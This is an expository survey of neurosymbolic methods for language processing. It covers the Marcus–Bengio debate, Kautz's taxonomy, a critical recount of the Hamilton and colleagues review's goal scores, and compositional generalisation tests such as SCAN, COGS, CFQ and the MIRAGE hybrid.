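# Neurosymbolic methods for language tasks: goals, results and unsolved problems

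## What neurosymbolic methods are and what they promise for language

Neurosymbolic methods are artificial intelligence techniques that combine a neural network, which learns from examples, with a symbolic component, which applies stated rules to explicit symbols. In language applications, the neural network is now usually a language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The symbolic component may be a logic, a computer program, a grammar or a knowledge graph, which stores facts as labelled links between entities (such as "Dublin, capital of, Ireland"). Researchers have built such combinations since at least the 1990s, and interest rose steeply around 2020. Advocates hope that a combined system will generalise better than a neural network alone, show how it reached its answers, learn from less data, carry over to new subjects and reason more reliably.

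Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, require that one component of a neurosymbolic system inform the other. A product that sends letters to a neural network and spreadsheets to a rule engine, with no exchange of information between the two, may be good engineering but falls outside their definition.

### What each component does well and badly

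A neural network computes an output from an input by arithmetic on a very large set of numerical weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Inside the network, a concept such as "dog" is a pattern spread over many numbers. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, call this a distributed representation and contrast it with a localist one, in which each concept has its own identifier. Distributed representations suit learning and handle noisy material such as speech and ordinary prose well, but they are hard to read, and it is hard to predict what the network will do on inputs very different from its training examples.

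The psychologist Gary Marcus (2020) gave a toy example of this last problem in *The Next Decade in AI*. A simple network is trained on pairs of binary numbers in which the output copies the input, such as 0010 and 0010, or 1010 and 1010. All the training numbers are even, so they end in 0. The trained network copies new inputs such as 1110 and 0110 correctly, but it turns 1111 into 1110, keeping the last digit at 0 as it was in training. A person looking at the same pairs sees at once that the rule is to copy the input. Marcus concedes that such results depend on how the problem is encoded, and the network is far simpler than a language model, so the example illustrates a type of failure but doesn't show how common it is in modern systems.

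A conventional program does not have this problem. In f(x) = x, the program binds the variable x to whatever number it receives, so the operation works on 1111 as well as on any other number. But as Marcus grants, operations over variables do not explain learning, so someone has to write the rule or find another way to obtain it. Symbolic reasoners can also be very slow, because the number of possible derivations may grow very rapidly as facts and rules are added.

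d'Avila Garcez and Lamb express the contrast through the two quantifiers of logic, "for all" and "there exists". A statement about all dogs is easy to reason with, since one can apply it to any dog, but hard to learn, since in principle a learner would have to meet every dog. With "some dog is green" it is the other way round: one green dog is enough to learn it, while a reasoner has to invent a name for the unknown dog and carry it through the argument. Much of the appeal of joining the two kinds of system comes from this asymmetry.

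### A small example: Rex the dog

Take the sentences "Every dog barks" and "Rex is a dog". First-order logic, a formal language with predicates, connectives such as "and" and "if", and the two quantifiers, renders them as:

∀x (Dog(x) → Barks(x))

Dog(rex)

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and the arrow means "if … then". A solver, a program that derives answers from formal statements by exact rules, matches Dog(x) against Dog(rex) and binds x to rex. It then substitutes rex into the rule to get Dog(rex) → Barks(rex). The second premise satisfies the condition, so the solver concludes Barks(rex). The premises entail this conclusion, which means it must be true if they are. The steps would be the same for a dog with any other name, or for an invented animal.

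Translating the sentences into formulas is a separate step called formalisation. A neural component is useful here because people can word the same premise in many ways. A system in which a language model formalises the problem and a solver computes the answer is called a solver pipeline.

The example also shows the main problem with this approach. Suppose the language model writes ∀x (Dog(x) ∧ Barks(x)), with "and" in place of "if … then". The formula then states that everything is a barking dog. The solver still derives the right answer, Barks(rex), but from a premise that nobody asserted, and it would also derive that a cat barks. The solver guarantees that the conclusion follows from the formulas, but it can't detect that the formulas misstate the original text.

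Solvers also lack the background knowledge that readers bring to a text. Hamilton and colleagues give the example "Hazel is an Australian Cattle Dog", from which any reader infers that Hazel is a dog. A solver needs the further premise that every Australian Cattle Dog is a dog. Exceptions cause another problem. In conversation, people still accept "dogs bark" after learning of a mute dog. But if a solver's premises state that all dogs bark and that Rex is a dog, adding that Rex is silent makes them contradictory, and classical logic then allows any conclusion. Nonmonotonic logics, which let a reasoner withdraw a conclusion given new evidence, exist partly for this reason.

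### Why language looked like a natural field

Language seems well suited to symbolic treatment because it is compositional: the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and on how they are combined. The logician Richard Montague made this idea mathematical in the 1970s by pairing each way of combining expressions with a way of combining their meanings. For example, "every" stands for a function that takes two properties, P and Q, and returns ∀x (P(x) → Q(x)). Applied to "dog" and "barks", it returns the formula about dogs above; applied to "lawyer" and "objects", it returns the same kind of formula about lawyers. A finite set of words and rules can therefore cover an unlimited number of sentences, including new ones. If all of a language worked this way, understanding a sentence would mean translating it into a formula and then calculating with it.

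ELIZA, an early program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote around 1965, kept up a superficial conversation using a small set of hand-written patterns. Systems of the 1970s and 1980s relied heavily on grammar and logic. In the 1990s, researchers turned from writing rules to estimating statistical regularities from collections of text. According to Hamilton and colleagues, work on meaning declined for about a decade. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, brought the two traditions back together in a large mixture of text retrieval, knowledge representation and machine learning. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, then shifted the emphasis back towards learning from text alone.

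Researchers had good reasons to turn to statistics, since hand-built systems were cumbersome and scaled badly. People also do not reason much like logicians, so a system that admits only valid inferences can miss what a speaker plainly meant. Yet language still seemed to need both statistical and symbolic methods. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb consider language understanding probably the most complete application area for neurosymbolic AI. In one of their examples, Daniel picks up the milk, goes to the bedroom, puts the milk on the table and goes to the bathroom, and the task is to say where the milk is. Answering requires both interpreting loosely worded sentences and keeping exact track of a changing situation.

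### Marcus, Bengio and the question of built-in symbols

Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (learning with many-layered neural networks), publicly debated whether a network could acquire the exact part by itself in Montreal on 23 December 2019. Hamilton and colleagues quote the two positions. Marcus held that "expecting a monolithic architecture to handle abstraction and reasoning is unrealistic", while Bengio held that "sequential reasoning can be performed while staying in a deep learning framework".

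Much useful knowledge is abstract and applies to open-ended classes of things. For example, if you break a bottle that holds a liquid, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the size of the bottle or the kind of drink. Marcus argued that manipulating symbols through variables is the only known way to handle such knowledge reliably. Because this method does not learn and deep learning does, Marcus concluded that a hybrid of the two is needed. Marcus also cited evidence that seven-month-old infants pick up the pattern in "la ta ta" and recognise it in syllables they have not heard before.

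Bengio accepted much of the diagnosis. In a keynote twelve days earlier, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2019) borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, sequential thinking (System 2). He wanted to extend deep learning from the fast kind, which it already did, to the slow kind. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) later set out the plan in detail. It proposed several inductive biases, which are preferences for certain solutions that designers build into a network or its training. One is a preference for generic rules with variables. Instead of learning only that "if John is hungry then he looks for food", the network would learn that for all X, if X is human and hungry, X looks for food, with some probability. It would learn such rules as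 reusable pieces and select, step by step, which piece to apply to which individual. Goyal and Bengio acknowledged that how to combine these biases in one system was still an open question.

So both men wanted variables and general rules, but they disagreed about where these should come from. Marcus wanted explicit operations on symbols built into the architecture, while Bengio wanted networks shaped so that something equivalent would develop through learning. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reported that they shared common ground on hybrid systems and differed over terminology and history, which suggests that they disagreed less than the debate's billing implied. Neither thought that more data and computing power would be enough. That was closer to the view of Rich Sutton, who argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods which exploit computation win in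 the long run. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples came from closed domains such as games and speech recognition.

The evidence at the time was mostly anecdotal and is now dated. Marcus reported that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, gave seventeen as the number of frogs on a log after starting with six, losing two and gaining three. Marcus and Ernest Davis later asked its successor, GPT-3, how to get a dining table through a doorway that was too narrow, and it proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half. Current models routinely answer such questions correctly, mostly because of larger training runs and training on reasoning that the model writes out step by step. This counts heavily against Marcus's prediction that systems without explicit, structured models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2". A defender of the prediction might answer that today's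 networks have formed such models internally, but that is Bengio's approach.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) observe in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that symbolic methods are already central to the development of frontier models, which use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers both as tools and as sources of training signal. There is no longer serious doubt that neural networks can reason in sequence. The open question is how much an explicit symbolic component adds to a network that already does so, and the answer may depend on how the two are combined.

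### Six types of combination, or four

The most cited scheme for classifying neurosymbolic methods has six types. The computer scientist Henry Kautz presented it in an award lecture in early 2020. He published little about it beyond the talk and its slides, so later writers have had to interpret the types, and their interpretations differ in places. Hamilton and colleagues group the six types into four categories with plainer names.

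| Kautz's type | How the parts join | Example with language | Simpler group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. symbolic Neuro symbolic | Symbols go in, a network processes them, symbols come out | Machine translation | Sequential |
| 2. Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program is in charge and calls a network for certain decisions | A program walks through the structure of a web page to answer a question, and calls the language model BERT to interpret the text | Nested |
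| 3. Neuro; Symbolic | A network and a symbolic reasoner do different jobs and exchange results | A network turns a question about a picture into a small program, which then runs on the objects detected in the picture | Cooperative |
| 4. Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | Symbolic knowledge goes into the network's training examples, structure or weights | A player of text adventures learns logical rules for the commands "go" and "take" | Compiled |
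| 5. Neuro_Symbolic | Rules become penalties during training | A network learns from logical axioms together with word vectors (lists of numbers that capture how words are used) | Compiled |
| 6. Neuro[Symbolic] | A symbolic reasoning engine works inside the network | Hamilton and colleagues found none | None |

Type 1 stretches the idea of a neurosymbolic system, since it includes nearly every language model. Hamilton and colleagues therefore admit a system to the sequential group only if its input draws on some symbolic knowledge, such as rules or a knowledge graph. *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2021) leaves Type 6 uninterpreted because its meaning is unclear. A language model that calls a solver as a tool is closer to the cooperative group, though it might seem to fit Kautz's notation for Type 6. The reasoning happens outside the network, and the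 model and solver pass results back and forth.

The compiled group is the least intuitive. One example is Logic Tensor Networks, a type 5 method that lets statements be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the network gives "Rex is a dog" the value 0.9 and "Rex barks" the value 0.4. Under one standard definition, from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, the truth of "if A then B" is the smaller of 1 and 1 − A + B. The rule "if Rex is a dog, then Rex barks" therefore has the value 1 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.5. It is half satisfied, and training can add the missing 0.5 to the network's error. Raising "Rex barks" to 0.9 removes this penalty, but so does lowering "Rex is a dog" to 0.4, and nothing in the rule itself favours the first, more sensible fix.

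A compiled rule therefore only encourages compliance. Marra and colleagues stress that penalties permit trade-offs and give no guarantee on future inputs, whereas a symbolic layer that stays in place when the system is in use can check or reject an output, and can itself be inspected. The choice of architecture thus affects which of the promised benefits a system could deliver, even in principle. Kautz's scheme has rivals, and *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that none is universally accepted.

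### Five goals, and what would count as meeting them

Hamilton and colleagues drew five goals from earlier surveys and used them to score 59 studies of language systems. They define the goals briefly, and a goal is useful only if one can tell when a system has reached it.

Out-of-distribution generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs that differ systematically from the training data. Researchers test for it by holding back a whole class of cases from training, such as all sentences above a certain length or all those that combine two familiar words in an unfamiliar way. A neurosymbolic system meets the goal if its accuracy on that class stays near its accuracy on ordinary cases, and if a network without the symbolic component, trained on the same data, does worse. It is hard to establish that the test cases are new to a language model trained on much of the web.

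Interpretability requires more than a readable explanation, since a system can print a plausible story that had no part in producing its answer. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb insist on fidelity, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Tests of interpretability should check whether changing a step in the explanation changes the answer accordingly, and whether people can use the explanation to find and correct mistakes. Marra and colleagues point out that even a faithful logical trace explains only the symbolic computation, not how the network arrived at its symbols. For example, the derivation about Rex does not explain why a network classified Rex as a dog.

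Learning from less data is easier to measure. Researchers can train the combined system and a plain network on increasing amounts of the same data, then compare how many examples each needs to reach a given accuracy. Goyal and Bengio describe built-in structure as "training data in disguise" and expect its advantage to shrink when data are abundant, so a gain at a hundred examples may disappear at a million. A fair comparison also counts the hours experts spent writing rules, because that labour is also an input.

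Transfer means that a system trained in one domain, such as film reviews, performs about as well in another, such as medical notes. It overlaps with out-of-distribution generalisation, but in transfer the subject matter and often the task itself change, and the system may see a few new examples. Whether a neurosymbolic system has transferred also depends on what had to be changed for the new domain. If specialists must write new rules for every domain, the network may have transferred, but the system as a whole has not.

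Reasoning is the hardest of the five to define. Hamilton and colleagues start from an encyclopedia's definition of reasoning as drawing inferences appropriate to the situation. They separate formal reasoning, which follows strict rules, from commonsense reasoning, which is ambiguous and often wrong. Formal reasoning can be tested precisely. Changing "every dog barks" to "no dog barks" should flip the answer about Rex, while replacing the words with invented ones should leave it unchanged. A system that passes many such variations is following the premises, and one that fails them was probably relying on familiar phrasing. Commonsense reasoning has no comparable standard, so people have to judge it, and they disagree.

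Hamilton and colleagues also proposed that reasoning is the means to the other four goals. The Rex example makes this idea attractive because one explicit rule covers dogs that nobody has met, produces a derivation that people can read, and needs no recordings of barking. If the idea is right, language systems that reason should tend to meet the other goals too, which we can check against published studies.

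## Literature reviews that count the goals met

Hamilton and colleagues collected 59 published language systems and recorded which of the five goals each study's authors reported as met. They answered the question in their title with "we are not there yet", and also concluded that compiled systems, which build logic into a network's weights or training, satisfy the most goals. The first conclusion holds up reasonably well, but the second depends on how one counts, and the table behind it appears to contain an error.

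### From 21,462 search results to 59 studies

The search covered peer-reviewed papers from the previous three years in Scopus, a large index of academic publications. It paired neural terms such as "deep learning" with symbolic ones such as "logic" and "reasoning", and returned 21,462 results. Before checking what the papers were about, Hamilton and colleagues kept only those from 29 highly ranked publishers. This removed 19,560 papers (91%) and left 1,902 to screen.

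Two researchers independently screened a sample of the 1,902 papers and often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters would agree on half the papers by chance, a kappa of 0.33 means they agreed on about two thirds. The researchers found that abstracts often didn't make clear whether the neural and symbolic parts were integrated. They wrote a shared glossary, skimmed the full text of all 1,902 papers and settled their remaining disagreements by discussion. That left 181 papers, which a closer reading reduced to 59. They didn't report a second kappa, so it is unclear how much the glossary helped.

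Hamilton and colleagues included only studies that presented a new architecture and excluded software pipelines assembled from existing models. Most current solver pipelines join an existing language model to an existing solver, so this rule would probably have excluded them. The 59 studies also date from about 2018 to 2021, and more of them used recurrent networks than Transformers, which came later. The review therefore describes an earlier generation of systems, mostly small networks that researchers trained for one task and combined with rules or a knowledge graph.

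### What the promise score counts

Hamilton and colleagues marked each goal "yes" or "no" for each study and called the number of yeses the study's promise score. A "yes" means that the study reported meeting the goal. A study that never mentioned interpretability gets a "no" for it, even if its system was interpretable.

One study, on text adventure games, met all five goals. Six met four, and twelve met none. Together, the 59 studies met 96 of a possible 295 goals, or about a third. Reasoning was the goal met most often, by 34 studies, followed by interpretability (20), generalisation beyond the training data (15), learning from less data (15) and transfer (12). Hamilton and colleagues noted that explicit reasoning still often needs hand-written rules for each domain, which makes a system hard to move to another one.

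The review also found that many studies that used linguistic structure, such as grammatical analyses of sentences, met none of the five goals. This goes against the intuition that language is a natural field for these methods. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers may have wanted only better accuracy and never looked at the goals.

Hamilton and colleagues also reported that the studies they reviewed did not support the proposal that reasoning is the means to the other four goals. In their study-by-study results, the 34 studies that claim reasoning report meeting an average of 1.06 of the other four goals, compared with 1.04 for the 25 that don't claim it.

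| Goal | Studies that report it | Among the 34 that claim reasoning | Among the 25 that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 20 | 15 (44%) | 5 (20%) |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | 15 | 7 (21%) | 8 (32%) |
| Learning from less data | 15 | 7 (21%) | 8 (32%) |
| Transfer | 12 | 7 (21%) | 5 (20%) |

Interpretability is the only goal associated with reasoning, perhaps because papers that describe a system's explicit rules tend to use both words. Thirteen of the 34 studies claim reasoning and nothing else. Hamilton and colleagues suggested that either the studies implemented the wrong kind of reasoning for the other goals or the techniques were promising but immature. A simpler explanation is that "reasoning" was one of the search terms and covers such different things that it predicts very little.

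Studies with explicit reasoning met 37.8% of their possible goals (51 of 135), and those with implicit reasoning met 29.4% (53 of 180). Hamilton and colleagues called reasoning explicit if a system applied rules or logic during or after training, and implicit if the system first turned its symbolic knowledge into vectors and left the rest to the network. Four studies used both kinds and count in both groups.

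The gap is less than half a goal per study. Without the four overlapping studies, the figures are 37.4% and 28.1%, a difference that is not statistically significant at the usual threshold even when every goal is counted as an independent observation. Counting them that way overstates the significance, because one team's claims about one system tend to be correlated. Part of the gap is also nearly true by definition, since a system that still has visible rules after training is easier to call interpretable.

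### Do compiled systems meet the most goals?

In the review's summary table, compiled systems come third out of four on "promise ratio", the share of possible goals met, although the abstract states that they lead to the most goals being satisfied. Nested systems, in which a symbolic program calls a network, have a ratio of 45%. Cooperative systems, in which a network and a symbolic reasoner exchange results, have 40%. Compiled systems have 29.5%, and sequential systems, which feed symbolic knowledge into an ordinary network, have 21.6%.

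Part of the explanation is that a raw count and a ratio answer different questions. The preprint lists every study's score and category, so anyone can add them up:

| Category | Studies | Goals met | Goals possible | Ratio from the listed scores | Ratio in the summary table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 21 | 42 | 105 | 40.0% | 29.5% |
| Cooperative | 9 | 18 | 45 | 40.0% | 40% |
| Nested | 4 | 9 | 20 | 45.0% | 45% |
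| Sequential | 25 | 27 | 125 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| All | 59 | 96 | 295 | 32.5% | not given |

The abstract is right that compiled systems met the most goals in total, 42 of 96. But there are more than twice as many compiled studies as cooperative ones, and both groups averaged exactly two goals per study.

The other part of the explanation is that 29.5% is almost certainly a mistake. It would correspond to 31 goals out of 105, but the individual scores add up to 42. The other three ratios match the individual scores exactly. The review also gives inconsistent group sizes, with 23 sequential and 23 compiled studies in the text but 25 and 21 in the appendix. With the grouping in the text, the compiled ratio would be about 37%, still well above 29.5%.

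*Is neuro-symbolic AI meeting its promises in natural language processing?* appeared in its final version in the journal *Semantic Web* in 2024, with the same problems. It repeats the abstract's claim, the four ratios and the mismatch in group sizes. It also states that the seven highest-scoring studies are all cooperative or compiled, but its appendix classifies four as compiled, two as cooperative and one as nested.

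Nested systems rank first, but this means little because the ranking is based on only four studies. The system in one of them, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, met four goals. Without that study, the ratio for nested systems drops from 45% to 33%.

A gap remains between sequential systems, at about 22%, and the other three groups, at about 41% combined. This fits the idea that tighter integration helps, but the gap may reflect what researchers chose to write about as much as what their systems could do. Only two of the 25 sequential studies used the label "neurosymbolic", compared with 22 of the other 34. Across the whole review, studies that used the label reported 2.0 goals on average and the rest 1.3. Researchers who think of their work as neurosymbolic know what the field promises and are more likely to mention it in their papers. Hamilton and colleagues also wrote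 that they did not have enough results for definitive conclusions, and that many of the sequential systems were not truly integrated.

### Why the scores are weak evidence

The promise score has no threshold. A team that claims its system learns from less data gets one point, whether the system matched a baseline with a tenth of the training examples, as one system for answering questions about pictures did, or the dataset was just small. The score also gives each goal equal weight and treats every study as if it could have pursued all five. Hamilton and colleagues stressed that they weren't judging the success of individual studies, many of which had other aims.

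Readers also cannot compare the systems directly, because nearly every study used its own dataset and measures. All 59 studies reported performance equal to or better than their baselines. These results are unlikely to represent everything that researchers tried, and they suggest that failures mostly went unpublished. The filter for prestigious publishers may have made this bias worse.

Checking the claims independently would also be difficult. Hamilton and colleagues applied a nine-item quality questionnaire and found that more than 85% of the studies met each of the first six requirements, such as a clear research question and evidence that supports the findings. But over 80% did not provide source code or details of the computing environment. The average quality score was still 76.5%, so reproducibility counted for little in the score.

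A shared benchmark would help with some of this, but researchers could game it. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 2022 workshop at IBM where Marcus argued that existing benchmarks have this problem, because with enough attempts a model becomes very good at one test without solving the underlying reasoning problem. The panellists agreed that a good benchmark needs a large variety of tasks. *Benchmarking in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026) adds a reason why common tests have been slow to appear. It sorts popular frameworks into three families by how they treat logic and uncertainty, and finds that researchers apply them to tasks and benchmarks that reflect their different strengths. If each family works on problems that suit it, we can't tell which method is better by comparing high scores from different papers.

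### What the studies meant by "reasoning"

Hamilton and colleagues found that the 34 studies that claim reasoning don't all mean the same thing by it, which makes the figure less informative. In a study of causal language, reasoning means linking causes to effects, as in "If I drop the glass, it will break". In a study of opinions on social media, it means analogy, supported by a graph of everyday concepts. In a question-answering study, it means applying rules to pairs of things and the relation between them, such as inferring that a box is in the house because the box is in the kitchen and the kitchen is in the house. A team working on sentence classification chose fuzzy logic, which allows partial truth, because of its "resemblance to human reasoning and natural language". Another team, which translated maths problems into formal solutions, meant the steps that people can describe when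 they explain how they reached a conclusion.

Bianchi and colleagues divided reasoning into common sense, which they located in associations between words, and structured inference from logical axioms. This division resembles Kahneman's fast and slow thinking, a popular analogy in the field. Kahneman told a debate audience in 2020 that the idea "may have been adopted more than it should have been".

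These definitions lead to different verdicts on the same system. Suppose a network reads the sentence about the glass and correctly labels the drop as the cause and the breaking as the effect. It has reasoned by the causal definition but not by the step-by-step one, because it didn't describe the glass falling and hitting a hard floor. A logician would object that the conclusion doesn't follow without further premises about glass and floors. Schon and colleagues require a reasoner to cope with contradictory and changing evidence, draw on enormous background knowledge and combine several logics. By that standard, the network should also withdraw its conclusion if told that the glass landed on a cushion.

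Hamilton and colleagues considered this last view the most plausible, and noted that it implies no particular theory of reasoning. They criticised researchers who, as is common, appeal to how people think, accept that human thinking is full of errors, and then build a component designed solely for logical validity. The problem is smaller for tasks with exact answers, such as maths word problems. They advised choosing the kind of reasoning to suit the task rather than a theory of the mind. They supported this advice with a theory from neuroscience, and admitted with some humour that they had done what they criticised in others.

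Researchers may never agree on a single definition. Hamilton and colleagues doubt that any one logic could cover all 48 categories in Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs's formal theory of everyday psychology. Authors could still help by stating which kind of inference they mean and what result would count as failure, so that others can test the claim.

### Whether later reviews do better

Akter, Sultan and Cuzzocrea (2025) cover the same field in *Neuro-Symbolic Methods in Natural Language Processing*. They fault Hamilton and colleagues for not exploring the range of reasoning techniques in enough depth. They sort systems by their symbolic method: first-order logic, knowledge representation and ontologies (formal descriptions of the concepts in a domain), sets of primitive operations, rule-based reasoning, and natural logic, which draws inferences directly from the wording of sentences. This is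 a reasonable way to avoid having to settle what reasoning is. They then grade eight representative systems as low, middle or high on semantic understanding, scalability, versatility and interpretability. They don't describe a search procedure or any rules for assigning the grades.

Four of the eight systems also appear in the earlier review, where Hamilton and colleagues gave them promise scores of five, four, three and zero. Akter and colleagues gave all four identical grades, including "high" for interpretability. The system that scored zero adds domain knowledge, written as logical predicates, to a neural network that answers questions about research articles. Hamilton and colleagues recorded no claim of interpretability for it. Neither team tested whether a reader could follow any of the four systems. Akter and colleagues seem to have based their grades on the symbolic method each system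 uses, and so to have assumed the benefit that a review ought to examine.

Colelough and Regli (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*, were more systematic. They started with 1,428 papers from across neurosymbolic AI, kept 392, and then required public code, which left 167. After reading these, they based their percentages on 158. The code requirement addresses one of the worst problems in the Hamilton sample, where most studies were hard to reproduce. But they exempted papers on meta-cognition (systems that monitor and adjust their own reasoning), and others still have to run the public code to check the results.

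More importantly, Colelough and Regli counted papers by topic and did not assess whether the systems achieved anything. Their earlier workshop version, Colelough and Regli (2024), concludes that research has concentrated on learning and inference and that significant gaps remain in explainability and trustworthiness. That conclusion is useful for deciding what to study next, but enough papers on explainability would close the gap in the literature even if none of their systems could explain anything. Unlike Hamilton and colleagues, Colelough and Regli did not report agreement between raters or a quality score for each study. Their review also covers the whole field, so it provides little information about language in particular.

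A narrower review can look at one goal more closely. Hamilton and colleagues considered examining each goal separately but decided that each was a field of study in itself. Michel-Deletie and Sarker reviewed interpretability alone in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, and conceded in their cover letter that their review of the latest trends was no longer quite up to date. In *An Overview of Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks for Software Development*, Ferrante, Forti and Soldani surveyed open-source tools for building neurosymbolic systems and found their designs so fragmented that developers, too, struggle to compare them systematically.

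None of these reviews fixes the main fault of the promise score, which is that it relies on what authors say about their own systems. A review can standardise how it records claims, but it can't supply the missing comparison between a system and the same system without its symbolic component. Marra and colleagues, in their workshop synthesis of November 2026, still call it a research hypothesis that encoding logical knowledge reduces the need for training data and improves generalisation. The encouraging generalisation results they cite come from sorting, graph problems, adding long numbers and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, none of which is a language task.

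## Controlled tests of generalisation to new combinations

Controlled tests can supply some of the comparisons that the reviews lack. Researchers write a small language with known rules, generate thousands of sentences from it and train a system on some of them. The training set leaves out certain combinations of words and rules but includes each of those words and rules in other sentences. A system that has learned the rules should handle the missing combinations, while one that has only learned which phrases are common should fail.

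The idea behind these tests goes back to a 1988 argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. People who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John", and they took this as evidence that the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same operations. They called this property systematicity and thought it very unlikely to emerge in a system without such structure. Modern tests measure compositional generalisation, the ability to correctly handle new combinations of familiar words and structures.

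### SCAN, COGS and CFQ

In SCAN, a system translates commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, none of them ambiguous. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, used SCAN to test recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word.

When they divided the commands at random and trained on 80% of them, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. With only 4% of the commands in training, accuracy was still about 93%. When they trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on those that need 24 to 48, the best score fell to 20.8%. Giving that network the correct length of each answer raised its score only to 60.2%. In a third split, the training set contained "jump" only as a one-word command, alongside every use of verbs such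 as "run" and "walk". The network had to interpret "jump twice" after training on "jump" and "run twice", and it failed badly. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (Noviello, Beger and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.40% for a plain Transformer trained on this split.

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved closer to English. In their test, a system translates a sentence into a logical formula. "A cobra helped a dog" becomes:

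cobra(x1) AND help.agent(x2, x1) AND help.theme(x2, x4) AND dog(x4)

Each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero. x2 is the act of helping, which the cobra performs and the dog receives. COGS has 21 kinds of new combination. In one, "cobra" appears in training only as the one who acts, and the test sentence is "The cobra froze", where something happens to the cobra. In another, training sentences nest clauses up to two levels deep ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced"), and test sentences nest them three to twelve levels deep.

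Kim and Linzen's networks scored 96–99% on new sentences of familiar kinds and 16–35% on the new combinations. Scores on the new combinations also varied by 6–8 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random starting point. New structures were harder than familiar words in new places. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) suggests this is because placing a known word in a new role means filling a slot in a fixed template, while a deeper or differently shaped sentence has no template in the training data.

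CFQ consists of questions that a system must turn into database queries. For example, "Who directed Elysium?" becomes a query for every x such that x is a person and x directed *Elysium*. Harder questions combine several relations, such as this one quoted in *-CFQ* (2020): "Which art director of [Stepping Sisters 1932] was a parent of [Imre Sándorházi]?"

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers et al., 2019), which introduced CFQ, measures how much the combinations of rules differ between training and test questions. The program that generates the questions records the rules used for each one (atoms) and the combinations of those rules (compounds). An algorithm then divides the questions so that atoms are about equally common in training and test, while the compounds differ as much as possible. Although the test questions look much like the training questions, accuracy falls steadily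 as the compounds diverge. This divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for only 11–22%.

These failures came from earlier, small networks (Kim and Linzen's Transformer had 9.5 million weights) that learned each test language from scratch. But the failures gave advocates of symbolic methods a clear problem to address, because a rule-based parser generalises to new combinations by design.

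### How a neurosymbolic system scored above 99% on SCAN

Noviello and colleagues built a hybrid called MIRAGE that scores 99.59% on the full set of SCAN commands, 99.35% on the long ones and 99.65% on the "jump" split. It combines a small Transformer of 1.19 million weights with a symbolic part that stores rules and tracks intermediate results.

Each rule describes a modifier, such as "twice" or "after", by how many arguments it takes on either side. A priority number settles which rule applies first, much as multiplication comes before addition in arithmetic. The Transformer receives the rules together with the command, and its only job is to mark which rule applies next. The symbolic part then replaces the marked words with a placeholder, writes down what the placeholder stands for and returns the shortened command to the Transformer. The command "jump left twice after walk" would go through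 these stages:

1. jump left twice after walk
2. P1 twice after walk (P1 = jump left)
3. P2 after walk (P2 = P1 twice)
4. P3 (P3 = P2 after walk)

The system then expands the placeholders. "After" means that the second part of the command is carried out first, so the result is WALK LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP. The Transformer never has to process the whole command at once, and a longer command just takes more passes.

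Noviello and colleagues trained a Transformer on an unlimited supply of randomly generated grammars, and not on SCAN, so that it learned to apply whatever rules it received. The training combinations were at most two levels deep. When they trained it on deeper combinations, it usually peaked below 50% on SCAN.

Noviello and colleagues built a good deal into MIRAGE by hand: the form that rules can take, the cycle of marking and replacing, the table of placeholders and the special symbols for priority. Either of two automatic procedures can produce the rules by searching example commands for shared patterns. But Noviello and colleagues describe the result as obtained "given a complete grammar specification", so the headline score measures how reliably MIRAGE applies correct rules. SCAN was generated from such rules, and an ordinary program containing them would score 100%.

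Two of their further experiments show how much accuracy depends on the rules. Removing the priority symbols lowered it to 71.92%. Shifting the number of arguments that each rule expects by one or two lowered it to 0.065%, which is below a plain network's accuracy on the "jump" split. In *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025) used rougher rules. They extracted templates such as "_ around _ twice" automatically from the training commands and had a Transformer work with them. This raised accuracy to 47.8% on the "jump" split and to about 20% on a split that holds back "around right" from training. Some errors arose because "turn around right" and "walk around right" fit the same template but require quite different actions.

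Noviello and colleagues also gave the rules to an ordinary Transformer trained directly on SCAN. It scored 0.03% on the "jump" split and 15.86% on long commands, about the same as without the rules. This is weaker evidence for the symbolic part than it appears, because the rules were the same in every training example, so training did little to make the network use them.

### What neural networks achieved without a symbolic component

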